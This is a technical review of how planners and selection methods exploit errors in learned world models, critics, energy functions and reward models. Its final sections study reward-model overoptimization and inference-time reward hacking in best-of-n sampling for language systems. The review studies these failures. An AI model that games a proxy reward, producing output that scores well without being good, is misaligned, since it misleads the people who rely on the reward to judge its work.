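Seven of the thirteen lose 14% or more, and these seven include all three models and both planners. No single model, planner or task explains the spread. CEM with LeWorldModel loses 47% on Reacher and 8% on PushT, while CEM on Wall loses 52% with DINO-WM and 14% with JEPA-WM. The zeros at the bottom come from about 50 problems each, so they are compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 6%.

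The adversarial rate includes turnover in which problems a planner solves, as well as any overall decline. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at one time or another, and these are the problems that count towards the rate. Its best single round solved about 83 of them, so it would have failed about a third even if it had stopped there. Part of the 52% is therefore turnover, with some problems solved early and lost and others solved late. The turnover is still a sign of model error. On all 61 Wall problems and all 21 Cube problems where Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with a failed one, the failed plan had the lower predicted cost.

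They then tested whether the predicted cost could distinguish final plans that failed from those that worked. A standard measure is the AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure as worse than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, and novelty scores did little better. The predicted cost should be expected to do poorly after a long search, because the planner has pushed it close to zero for every final plan, whether or not the plan works.

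### The labelling error in the Wall data

The Wall results have an unusually clear cause, which is an error in the training data. Each recording pairs camera images with stored positions of the agent. For every unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. The network learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal because the held-back recordings contained the same error. Its position forecasts covered half the true distance, so the planner could choose actions that were far too large in order to bring the forecast position to the goal. An agent that followed such a plan in the simulator could end up on the wrong side of the wall.

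Tian and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by briefly retraining the model on corrected position labels. CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The improvement came from the corrected labels rather than the additional training. On a set of 50 problems, the same training led to a success rate of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with the corrected ones.

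The most dramatic result in the study depends on a mistake in one dataset, so quoting the 52% as typical of learned world models overstates the case. But the mistake was in a public release that other researchers had used, and the planner exploited it even though ordinary validation did not reveal it. The mistake also can't explain all the losses in the table. Without the two DINO-WM entries for Wall, five of the other eleven combinations still lose 14% or more. On Cube, 97% of the planned actions lay within the range of the training data, so extreme actions can't be the main problem there. The planner had combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model predicted wrongly.

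### Gradient descent compared with CEM

Agrawal and colleagues measured the size of the error rather than the number of failed problems. Their *model-simulator gap* is a plan's realized cost minus its predicted cost, so a large positive gap means the plan is much worse than the model predicted. They tracked the gap during planning with DINO-WM on 50 PointMaze problems. Gradient descent steadily lowered the predicted cost but barely reduced the realized cost, so the gap widened during optimization. CEM lowered both, with almost no gap between them.

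Gradient descent may fail because it reaches states unlike the training data, where the model is unreliable, or because the cost surface is so rugged that it gets stuck in false minima. Retraining the model on trajectories the planner produced did not narrow the gap, but adversarial training, which smooths the surface, did. This suggests that ruggedness is the more likely cause.

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that CEM is robust to model error, which fits the PointMaze curves but not results on some other tasks. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM with DINO-WM solved all 50 of their PointMaze problems and lost none, but with the same planner they measured losses of 16% on Cube, 47% on Reacher and 52% on Wall. PointMaze is one of the two most forgiving tasks of the thirteen combinations, so we can learn a good deal about gradient descent from a comparison made there, but very little about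 the limits of CEM.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also measured gradient-based planning, using AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot walks through a maze. It carried out plans from 720 saved states after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps. The realized distance to the current target fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first ten gradient steps, then barely changed, reaching 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept shrinking, and the gap between the two almost doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. The slight rise at the end is much milder than the collapse on Wall, and the result resembles the case in the theory where more search wastes effort without doing much harm.

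The same experiment shows that a long search can tune plans to a model's errors until the model's ratings no longer help to choose among them. At each of 300 states, Liu and colleagues carried out eight action sequences taken from recordings and eight plans produced by gradient search, and checked how often the model had picked out the best of each eight. It did so 27.0% of the time for the recorded sequences and 12.0% for the optimized plans, compared with 12.5% by chance. It overrated the recorded sequences by 1.9 units on average and the optimized plans by 17.4. The search was still worth doing, because the optimized plan that the model chose ended 24.3 units from the target on average, compared with 30.1 for the chosen recording.

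*Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans with gradients, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in thirty test episodes of Acrobot Swingup, a task in which a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. *Dream-MPC* attributes this to a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, and warns that models of other environments may be less accurate.

### Failures with other causes

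A planner can fail even when the model has not overrated any plan. To identify such cases, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, take a problem that CEM failed to solve but for which they know a solution, and use the model to predict the cost of that solution. If the predicted cost is lower than that of every plan CEM tried, they call it a search failure, because the solution scores best under the model but CEM never found it. If CEM tried a plan whose predicted cost was as low as the known solution's or lower, they call it a scoring failure.

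Most failures on PushT were search failures (29 of 34 with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM), but on Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks for a simulated arm, all 67 of CEM's failures with DINO-WM were scoring failures. The distance-to-goal cost itself was sound. When Jia and colleagues applied it to what really happened, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but when they applied it to the model's forecasts, the AUROC was only 0.54. Among plans for the same task, the costs computed from forecasts ranked a success ahead of a failure in only 25% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. However, success required both the object and the robot's hand to end up in place, and in 35 of the 67 failures only the hand was out of place.

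Making the search four times larger helped on PushT, where the theory predicts an improvement. The larger search solved 70 of 96 problems with each model, while the standard search solved 62 with DINO-WM and 68 with JEPA-WM. On Meta-World, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, yet with DINO-WM it solved 43, compared with 45 for the standard search. With JEPA-WM, the number solved rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

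The type of failure depends on the model's accuracy as well as the task. On PushT, Jia and colleagues lowered only the precision of the numbers stored in the DINO-WM predictor. Scoring failures made up 22% of all failures at full precision, 80% at six bits and 100% at three bits. This is the most direct evidence that making the model worse, with the same search, shifts failures from missing good plans to scoring bad plans above good ones.

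On Wall, Jia and colleagues appear to contradict Tian and colleagues. CEM failed 25 of Jia and colleagues' 64 Wall problems, and in 19 of these the model predicted a lower cost for a scripted route through the door than for any plan in CEM's last round. Jia and colleagues define those as search failures, whereas Tian and colleagues blame overrated plans. Both descriptions can fit the same search. Suppose that after 11 rounds CEM has a plan that goes through the door and stops close enough to the goal to count as a success, but has only a moderate predicted cost. An overrated plan with a lower predicted cost then displaces it. A route that ended exactly on the goal would have had an even lower predicted cost, but CEM never sampled one. Tian and colleagues would record a lost problem. Jia and colleagues would record a search failure, because they compared the scripted route only with the last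 round's plans and could not see that CEM had found a working plan earlier.

Some failures would happen even with a perfect model. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) replaced the learned model with the simulator itself on sixteen Meta-World tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that came closest to the target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps. Nearly all of the failure at that distance therefore comes from judging a plan by how close it gets in a short time, which penalizes necessary detours such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it. A low success rate on a distant goal is therefore weak evidence that a planner has exploited its model's errors.

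Alrasheed and colleagues also ran one of the few checks against real robots. Using 2,958 recorded episodes from a physical arm, they tested whether models rank the recorded actions above random ones. The action-conditioned V-JEPA 2 model did so for targets one step ahead but was close to chance for targets ten steps ahead. Nobody ran the random actions on the arm, so the test can't show how a search on the real arm would have ended.

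### Searching for subgoals

For long tasks, some planners first search for intermediate states and then for the movements that reach them. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added an upper level of this kind to LeWorldModel. The upper level searches over *macro-actions*, vectors that each represent a stretch of movement, and a second network predicts the state that each macro-action leads to. This network was trained only on macro-actions that came from real movements, but CEM can propose any vector.

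On PushT problems with goals 50 steps away, the two-level planner solved 38.7%, compared with 52.7% for the original one-level planner. Caselli and colleagues compared the two-level planner's predicted states with the recorded ones at two stages. With macro-actions from real trajectories, the difference was 0.081 at the first stage and 0.216 at the second, since error usually grows with time. With macro-actions chosen by CEM, the differences were 0.347 and 0.011. CEM had found vectors for which the predicted final state was almost exactly the goal, but the predicted intermediate state was far from the recorded one.

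The chosen subgoals must have been poor, because the same lower-level planner succeeded 73.3% of the time when the experimenters gave it true intermediate states from the recordings. A detour alone would not have shown this, since there may be several good routes. When decoded into images, the chosen subgoals looked blurred and did not match any arrangement of the block that the disc could produce.

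Liu and colleagues saw something similar in AntMaze, where they could translate predicted subgoals into positions in the maze. In failed runs, 2.34% of the subgoals lay inside a wall, against 0.89% in successful runs. Most subgoals were therefore physically possible even in failed runs. However, a two-level planner gives the search a second network to exploit, and that network's inputs are abstract vectors without the natural limits a motor has.

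### Why success rates with replanning hide the effect

Published success rates usually come from agents that replan as they go. Agrawal and colleagues report that CEM with DINO-WM solves 82% of Wall problems, while Tian and colleagues report 39% with the same search budget. The problem sets were not identical, but the main difference is that Agrawal and colleagues' agent planned ten times and carried out only the first five moves of each plan.

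Replanning helps because each new search starts from a fresh camera image, which removes the error accumulated in the last forecast. If a plan goes wrong only in its later moves, the agent replans before making them. The agent also gets several attempts and needs only one to succeed. Under the Wall protocol released with DINO-WM, the first plan solved 54% of the problems and the second brought the total to 88%. Two independent attempts with a 54% chance each would have reached 79%, so a failed first plan probably tends to leave the agent in a better starting position.

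That protocol also conceals the decline by stopping each search after 10 rounds. Success on Wall peaks at round 11, so the reported success rate comes from just before it starts to fall. The limit may have been tuned for speed or for results.

How much replanning helps depends on whether the mistake can be undone. An agent on the wrong side of a wall can turn around, but replanning from a new camera image doesn't help a robot that has already broken a glass. On Cube, where the arm may have dropped the cube far from its target, a second plan raised CEM's success rate only from 0.64 to 0.70.

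Gradient descent did not fully recover on PointMaze either. Agrawal and colleagues measured 68% for it and 92% for CEM with ten rounds of replanning. Replanning can even make results worse. Many planners save time by starting each search from the previous plan. Boney and colleagues point out that the optimization then continues from one step to the next, so every action results from far more iterations than the configured number. In their tests with the two-legged runner, with replanning after every action, CEM still earned an average return of about 11,000. Unregularized gradient descent drove the simulator into unstable states, and they could not report a score for it.

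## Experiments on learned value, energy and distance functions

A planner can forecast correctly and still choose badly if the function that scores the forecast is wrong. In many systems that function also depends on a trained network, so the planner can exploit its errors. Researchers have studied critics, which predict the rewards that follow a plan; energy functions, which rate an answer directly; and the latent distance to a goal image.

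### Critics at the end of a short plan

A planner with a critic needs to look only a few steps ahead, which keeps the search manageable. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the benefit with a chain of states in which one action out of ten moves the agent forward and any other makes success impossible. Even with a perfect world model, a search through 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of including the right three-step sequence, but only about one chance in ten million of including the right ten-step one.

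TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang presented in 2024, looks three steps ahead. It comes from reinforcement learning, so it works with rewards instead of costs, and higher scores are better. It scores a sequence of actions by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{2}\gamma^h R(z_h,a_h) \;+\; \gamma^3\, Q\big(z_3,\pi(z_3)\big).$$

Here $R$ predicts the reward for each step, and the discount $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The critic $Q(z,a)$ predicts the total reward that follows from taking action $a$ in latent state $z$. A policy network $\pi$ supplies the action for $Q$ in the last term. It also proposes 24 of the 512 sequences that the planner, a form of MPPI, scores in each of six rounds. TD-MPC2 then executes one action and plans again.

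The critic accounts for most of the score. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the total is 100, with about 3 from the first three steps and about 97 from the critic. If rewards range from 0 to 1, two plans can differ by at most 3 points over those three steps, but a critic that overrates one plan's final state by 5% adds nearly 5 points to that plan's score.

The critic learns from recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$. Training moves its estimate towards

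$$r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

so part of the target is the critic's own estimate for the next state. The planner chose the recorded actions, but $\pi(s')$ is the action the policy would choose. When the two differ, the target relies on the critic's estimate for an action that the recordings seldom contain.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, argue that this mismatch between planner and policy allows overestimates to persist. An agent that acted on its policy would try an overrated action, get less reward than expected and correct the critic. A planner that looks three steps ahead may avoid the action, leaving the critic uncorrected. The training targets then pass the overestimate back to earlier states. The policy learns to choose whatever the critic rates highest, so it moves further from the planner's behaviour.

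Lin and colleagues measured the critic's error by running TD-MPC2's policy for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted return with the critic's prediction. The error was 15% for a one-legged hopper, whose actions consist of four numbers, and 231% for a trotting dog, whose actions consist of 36. For a humanoid robot with 61, it was 746% on a course of slopes and 2,159% when running. These figures measure the first of the two gaps, between predicted and realized cost, but for the policy rather than the plans that the agent carried out. The policy's low returns also make the largest percentages look worse. When *Dream-MPC* tested TD-MPC2 on the humanoid running task, the policy alone scored 8 points and the planner scored 136.

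Looking further ahead makes the planner less dependent on the critic. Under Lin and colleagues' worst-case bounds, a three-step planner with $\gamma = 0.99$ is about a third as sensitive to critic errors as an agent that acts greedily on the critic. On the humanoid running task, the critic's error grew almost linearly over two million training steps when the planner looked one step ahead. When it looked three steps ahead, the error grew faster at first and then slowed.

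Lin and colleagues' remedy, TD-M(PC)², adds a term to the policy's training objective that favours actions the planner was likely to choose. This keeps $\pi(s')$ close to recorded actions. The critic's estimates moved closer to actual returns, and the average return on thirteen humanoid tasks more than doubled. A policy that only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where it was tested, so most of the benefit probably comes from keeping the policy near the planner.

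*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) reports returns for TD-MPC2 and TD-M(PC)² on thirteen humanoid tasks. The mean return is 362 for TD-MPC2 and 674 for TD-M(PC)². TD-M(PC)² does better on every task except balancing on a board over a moving pivot, where both score about 100 against a target of 800. Bringing the policy closer to the planner is unlikely to help much when the planner hasn't solved the task either.

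### When adding a planner lowers the score

Chang and colleagues tested whether overestimation harms the planner itself. They added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment but acts through a policy. They also built a version that has ten critics and uses their lowest estimate, both as a training target and to score plans.

| Benchmark | MR.Q, policy only | With planner | With planner and lowest of ten critics |
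|---|---|---|---|
| Gym (5 simulated walking and running tasks) | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm called TD3, and the others are average returns divided by 1,000. Adding the planner cut the Gym score by more than half but raised the score on the humanoid with hands.

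A poor world model does not explain the losses. On a humanoid walking task, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 291 points out of 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 273, even though MR.Q rated plans more accurately. Its average error was 15 points, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2. As in the theory of selection, average error is a poor guide to the errors a planner will select.

The losses coincided with overestimation. This time Chang and colleagues compared the critic's predicted returns with those the agent actually earned when acting with the planner. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimates in nearly every environment. Of the 17 tasks they examined this way, planning helped only on Ant, a four-legged walker, which also had the smallest overestimate.

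Using the lowest of ten estimates reduced the overestimation and restored most of the lost performance, which supports the view that overestimation caused the loss. The version with ten critics also has three smaller changes, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of taking the minimum. In a narrower test, the training targets still used the minimum, but the planner scored plans with the critics' average. This lowered the Gym score by 0.33 and the score for the humanoid with hands by 0.19, which suggests that the planner exploits critic errors while it runs, in addition to any harm they do in training. On the DeepMind tasks, the change lowered the score by only 0.02, and even the corrected planner scored slightly below MR.Q without a planner.

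Critics don't always err on the high side. *DPMPC* (2026) divides a critic's error about the planner into two parts. Let $\hat V$ be the critic's estimate, $V^p$ the true value of following the policy, and $V^\pi$ the true value of following the planner. Then

$$\hat V - V^\pi = (\hat V - V^p) + (V^p - V^\pi).$$

The first bracketed term is the critic's error about the policy, which Lin and colleagues measured. The second is negative whenever the planner gets a higher return than the policy, so it can partly cancel an overestimate or turn it into an underestimate. On a dog-running task, *Dream-MPC* found a smaller overestimate for TD-MPC2 than Lin and colleagues found on similar tasks, and by the end of training it had become an underestimate. This result comes from three training runs on one task, but it is evidence that overestimation is not universal.

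Matching the policy to the planner would remove the second bracket, but this is hard. A typical policy network represents its choice of action as a single bell curve, while *DPMPC* shows that the planner's actions follow a mixture of several bell curves with different centres. Chang and colleagues found that the planner's choices also shift much more during training than the policy's do, so a policy that imitates recorded plans learns partly from outdated ones. Developers can plan again from old states to get fresh examples, but *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) points out that the new plans may contain actions on which neither the model nor the critic was well trained.

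### Designs and answers optimized by gradient

Offline design optimization is a simpler case of the same problem, with no world model or sequence of steps. Suppose a laboratory has measured the strength of many alloys containing up to 5% of some additive, and each percent added 2 units of strength. A network trained on these measurements may extend the trend and predict a gain of 40 units at 20%. An engineer who improves the recipe by following the network's gradient will arrive at such an alloy, which may turn out to be brittle. The laboratory would discover the gap between predicted and actual strength by making the alloy.

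Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues proposed *conservative objective models* for this setting in 2021. Alongside the usual training on recorded designs, they let the current network's gradient lead away from those designs and then train the network to give lower predictions at the points it reaches. If $f(x)$ is the predicted quality of design $x$ and $y$ the measured one, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{search}}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[f(x)]\Big).$$

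The first term fits the network to the measurements. The second lowers its predictions for designs that the search found and raises them for recorded designs, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of this effect. Moving away from the data therefore increases the predicted value less, but the network's prediction may also be too low for a new design that really is better.

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) applies gradient search to ordinary prediction. A transformer is the kind of network behind most language models, and it usually produces its prediction in one pass. An energy-based transformer instead takes a context $x$ and a proposed answer $\hat y$ and outputs their energy $E(x,\hat y)$. The system starts with a rough answer and improves it step by step:

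$$\hat y_{i+1} = \hat y_i - \alpha\,\nabla_{\hat y} E(x,\hat y_i),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the step size. For text, $\hat y$ is a set of probabilities for the next word, so it can change gradually.

Training runs the same descent that is used at run time, compares its answer with the correct one, and adjusts the network so that the descent ends closer to the correct answer. The network is therefore corrected at the points its own search reaches, which should make exploitable errors rarer, at least for searches about as long as those in training. A world model such as DINO-WM gets no such corrections, because its planner is used only after training.

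The paper also describes training methods that make the energy landscape smoother and closer to convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest region). They include adding noise to the descent, randomly varying the step size and number of steps, and resuming earlier descents from a stored buffer. In the paper's language tests, extra computation at inference improved energy-based transformers by 29% more than it improved a standard transformer. More steps therefore helped on average over the range tested, although some individual answers may have got worse as their energy fell.

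Even a smooth, convex landscape can produce such cases. Suppose the correct answer is 4 but the learned energy is $(\hat y-3)^2$, with its minimum at 3. A descent that starts at 6 and covers half the distance to the minimum at each step goes through 4.5, 3.75 and 3.38 and ends up close to 3. The energy falls at every step, but the error falls from 2 to 0.25 in the first two steps and then rises towards 1. Convexity ensures that the search can find the minimum, but not that the minimum is at the correct answer. This kind of energy function rates the answer itself rather than forecasting a later event, so a misplaced minimum belongs to the second gap, between realized cost and intended outcome.

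### Why a perfect world model would not fix the distance

Planners such as DINO-WM and LeWorldModel usually define cost as the distance between the predicted final latent state and the encoded goal image. If the world model were perfect, the predicted final state would equal the encoding of the real final image, so predicted cost would equal realized cost for every plan. Even then, the distance may not measure what the designers want, such as whether a block is in the right place.

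Suppose a latent state contains two numbers, the block's position and ten times the position of the robot's hand, both in centimetres. One plan puts the block exactly on its target but leaves the hand 1 cm off, so its squared latent distance to the goal is 100. Another puts the hand exactly on its target but leaves the block 5 cm off, for a squared distance of 25. A planner that minimises this distance picks the second plan, even with a perfect world model.

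The encoder can also lose a distinction altogether. When developers train the encoder and the predictor together, the encoder determines what the predictor has to predict, and states that look alike are easy to predict. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, prove that the usual training test can miss the loss. Suppose a robot pushes a block left or right from the same starting point, with equal probability, and the encoder gives both outcomes the same latent state. The predictor can forecast that state with zero error. If we instead ask a network to recover the action from the latent states before and after the push, it has to fail. With the pushes coded as −1 and +1, its best guess is 0 and its mean squared error is 1. In general, for actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, each made up of $d$ numbers, the error is at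 least

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{d}\,\|a_1-a_2\|^2.$$

Shi and colleagues therefore also trained LeWorldModel to recover each action from the latent states before and after it. They did not change the planner. On PushT, with the same recorded movements shown in 24 visual styles, the added task raised the success rate from 9.1% to 77.2%. With only one visual style, it raised the rate from 72.2% to 87.5%.

Shi and colleagues trained two further versions to find out whether the improvement came through the encoder. Success was 21.1% when the action-recovery task could not change the encoder and 9.4% when they shuffled the action labels, compared with 75.5% for a matched version with the full method. So the benefit depends on changing how the encoder represents real outcomes, although they did not directly measure how often the original encoder merged different outcomes. The improvement carried over poorly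 to new visual styles, where success was 13.4%.

### Comparing latent cost with real outcomes

Shi and colleagues measured the first gap separately. They carried out candidate plans, encoded the outcomes, and compared the plans' ranking by predicted latent cost with their ranking by realized latent cost. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.15 to 0.17 with the original training and 0.40 to 0.41 with the training that included action recovery. Among the tenth of plans with the lowest predicted cost, the share that were also in the lowest tenth by realized cost rose from about 16% to 27%, where chance would give 10%.

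So part of the improvement is in the forecasts, even though the added task acts on the encoder. Like any comparison of predicted with realized cost, the correlations don't reveal faults in the encoder, because it computes both costs. The success rates depend on the physical outcome, but they combine both gaps, since either a bad forecast or a bad distance can make a plan fail.

In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for measurements that predict a model's success without running the planner. They compared many trained models on Cube. The models' ranking by success had a correlation of 0.50 with their ranking by prediction loss, and 0.81 with their ranking by how well a small network could recover actions from real latent transitions. The study shows that accurate prediction is a weak guide to planning when the models differ in what their encoders preserve. It doesn't compare predicted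 with realized cost, so it measures neither gap by itself.

The real transitions matter here because a predicted transition can encode the action in a way that real transitions do not. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can pass it on in its output. Chen and colleagues trained one version of LeWorldModel to make actions recoverable from predicted transitions. On Cube, the recovery error for those transitions fell by about two thirds, but a network that had learned to recover actions from them did much worse on real ones. Success rose from 74% to 78%, whereas training on real transitions instead raised it to 84%. On TwoRoom, however, the version trained on predicted transitions did slightly better, reaching 94% compared with 92%.

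Action recovery is an incomplete test of a latent distance. Shi and colleagues tried a variant that recovered actions from the difference between consecutive latent states. Actions were about as easy to recover as with their main method, but the average success rate on PushT was 65.8% instead of 77.2%, with large variation between training runs. An encoder may preserve the effect of every action and still produce a distance that gives more weight to the pusher than to the block.

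To measure the second gap alone, researchers have to compute the latent distance from real outcomes and compare it with physical success. Jia and colleagues did this for DINO-WM on Meta-World and found that the two agreed well. DINO-WM's encoder is frozen, so training the predictor could not make the encoder represent different outcomes as the same. A better world model would have helped on those tasks, but better prediction alone might not have been enough on PushT with 24 visual styles, where LeWorldModel learned its own encoder.

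## Comparison with reward models for language systems

A *reward model* is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Developers usually start from a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a single score. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which one people prefer, and train the network so that its scores $r$ fit the formula

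$$\Pr(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

A response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities.

Developers often use a reward model's score in training, as the reward for reinforcement learning. They can also use it at run time in *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers have been measuring best-of-n for longer than latent planners, and with much larger samples.

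### How far best-of-n moves from the language model

The usual measure of search strength here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rank all the answers the language model might give by their score, and let $u$ be the share of answers that score lower than a given one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The best of $n$ answers lies below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence from the language model is therefore

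$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 300$ this is $5.70 - 1.00 = 4.71$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and for $n = 9{,}000$ it is 8.11. Since the density never exceeds $n$, best-of-n can make an answer at most $n$ times as likely as it was under the language model. If the language model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, best-of-300 returns it at most 300 times in a million, however much the reward model overrates it.

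### The measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Asking people to judge enough answers to trace a whole curve is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of those pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used best-of-n to select answers by the proxy's score and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

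The gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ is the initial gain per unit of $d$ and $\beta$ determines how quickly further search erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to $n = 60{,}000$.

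Under best-of-n, the curve declines slowly past its peak as $n$ increases, because $d$ grows slowly with $n$. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For $n = 300$, $d$ is 2.17. If a proxy's peak lay there, best-of-60,000 would still keep 79% of the peak gain, and the gain would not fall to zero until $n$ reached about 400 million.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so search could go further before the gold score fell. A larger language model gained less from search because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also optimized against the proxies with reinforcement learning, where the curve was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is not a fair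 way to compare search methods.

Using Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure, Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold-model score mainly to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Regressional failure alone would have slowed the rise without reversing it. Because the gold model defines what is good in their design, the results exclude any further error from human labels that fail to capture what people want.

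The 2022 study found no simple law for how results depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried values of $n$ up to 8,192. The peak gain in gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. With error-free labels, the square root form fitted significantly better for the larger proxies.

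Their theory explains why data help so slowly. If gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method of choosing answers can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Searching beyond the point where the KL divergence equals the second term can't raise this ceiling. When data are the limit, doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

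### When the curve has to turn down

Gao and colleagues fitted their curve to data. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive its general shape. They describe the rise and fall as "inevitable" for a broad class of methods, but their theorem is more limited than that word suggests. It concerns methods with one setting $\theta$, such as $n$ in best-of-n, and has three conditions:

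- Raising $\theta$ shifts probability towards higher-scored answers. Formally, for $\theta_2 > \theta_1$, the ratio $p_{\theta_2}(x)/p_{\theta_1}(x)$ strictly increases with the score $x$.
- The derivative of $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to $\theta$ is continuous in $x$ and strictly increases with it.
- The true reward is bounded.

The expected true reward is then either monotonic or has exactly one turning point. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, because the ratio is $(n_2/n_1)\,u^{n_2-n_1}$ and the derivative is $1/n + \ln u$.

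This allows true reward to rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. It rises and then falls only if higher scores go with higher true reward among the lowest-scored answers and with lower true reward among the highest-scored ones. A noisy reward model doesn't produce a fall if it still ranks its top answers in the right order on average.

When there is a peak, an algorithm called HedgeTune finds it. The developer collects a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the scores to ranks $u$, and solves

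$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

for $n$, where $r(u)$ is the true reward at rank $u$. Suppose $r(u) = u - u^{50}/2$. True reward then climbs to 0.92 at about the 94th percentile of the scores and drops to 0.5 at the very top. Best-of-n earns $n/(n+1) - n/(2n+100)$ on average. That is 0.49 for a single answer, 0.83 at the peak of $n = 11$, and 0.57 for $n = 300$.

HedgeTune can also tune *soft best-of-n*, which picks one of the $n$ answers at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is now the proxy score of answer $i$. MPPI weights plans in the same way but averages them, which is not possible with text. In a test where Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the 5% of answers it scored highest, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50.

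HedgeTune's obvious drawback is that it needs true rewards for the calibration sample. A close counterpart for planners is to stop the search at a round chosen on separate problems. When Tian and colleagues did this with CEM, it recovered the peak success rate on Wall and Cube but gained nothing on TwoRoom. Using one stopping point for every problem is a compromise, because further search starts to hurt at different rounds on different problems.

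### How often reward models fail at the top

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked for the downturn in a wide range of reward models, on tasks where a program can check the answer. They plotted the average correctness of answers at each score rank, and proved that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than this *calibration curve*. The rank at which the calibration curve turns also determines how large $n$ must be before the downturn appears. A defect confined to the top 0.1% of answers has almost no effect at $n = 10$ but a large one at $n = 1{,}000$. Standard reward-model benchmarks average over all ranks, yet at $n = 64$ almost half of the returned answers come from the top 1%.

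Thirteen reward models were tested on five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. On that task, correctness with Eurus-RM-7B peaked when the model chose from $n = 2$ answers and was 5.9 percentage points lower by $n = 32$. With three other models, any selection reduced correctness, and the loss reached between 7.6 and 17.1 points by $n = 32$. One of these three has 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can fail this way too.

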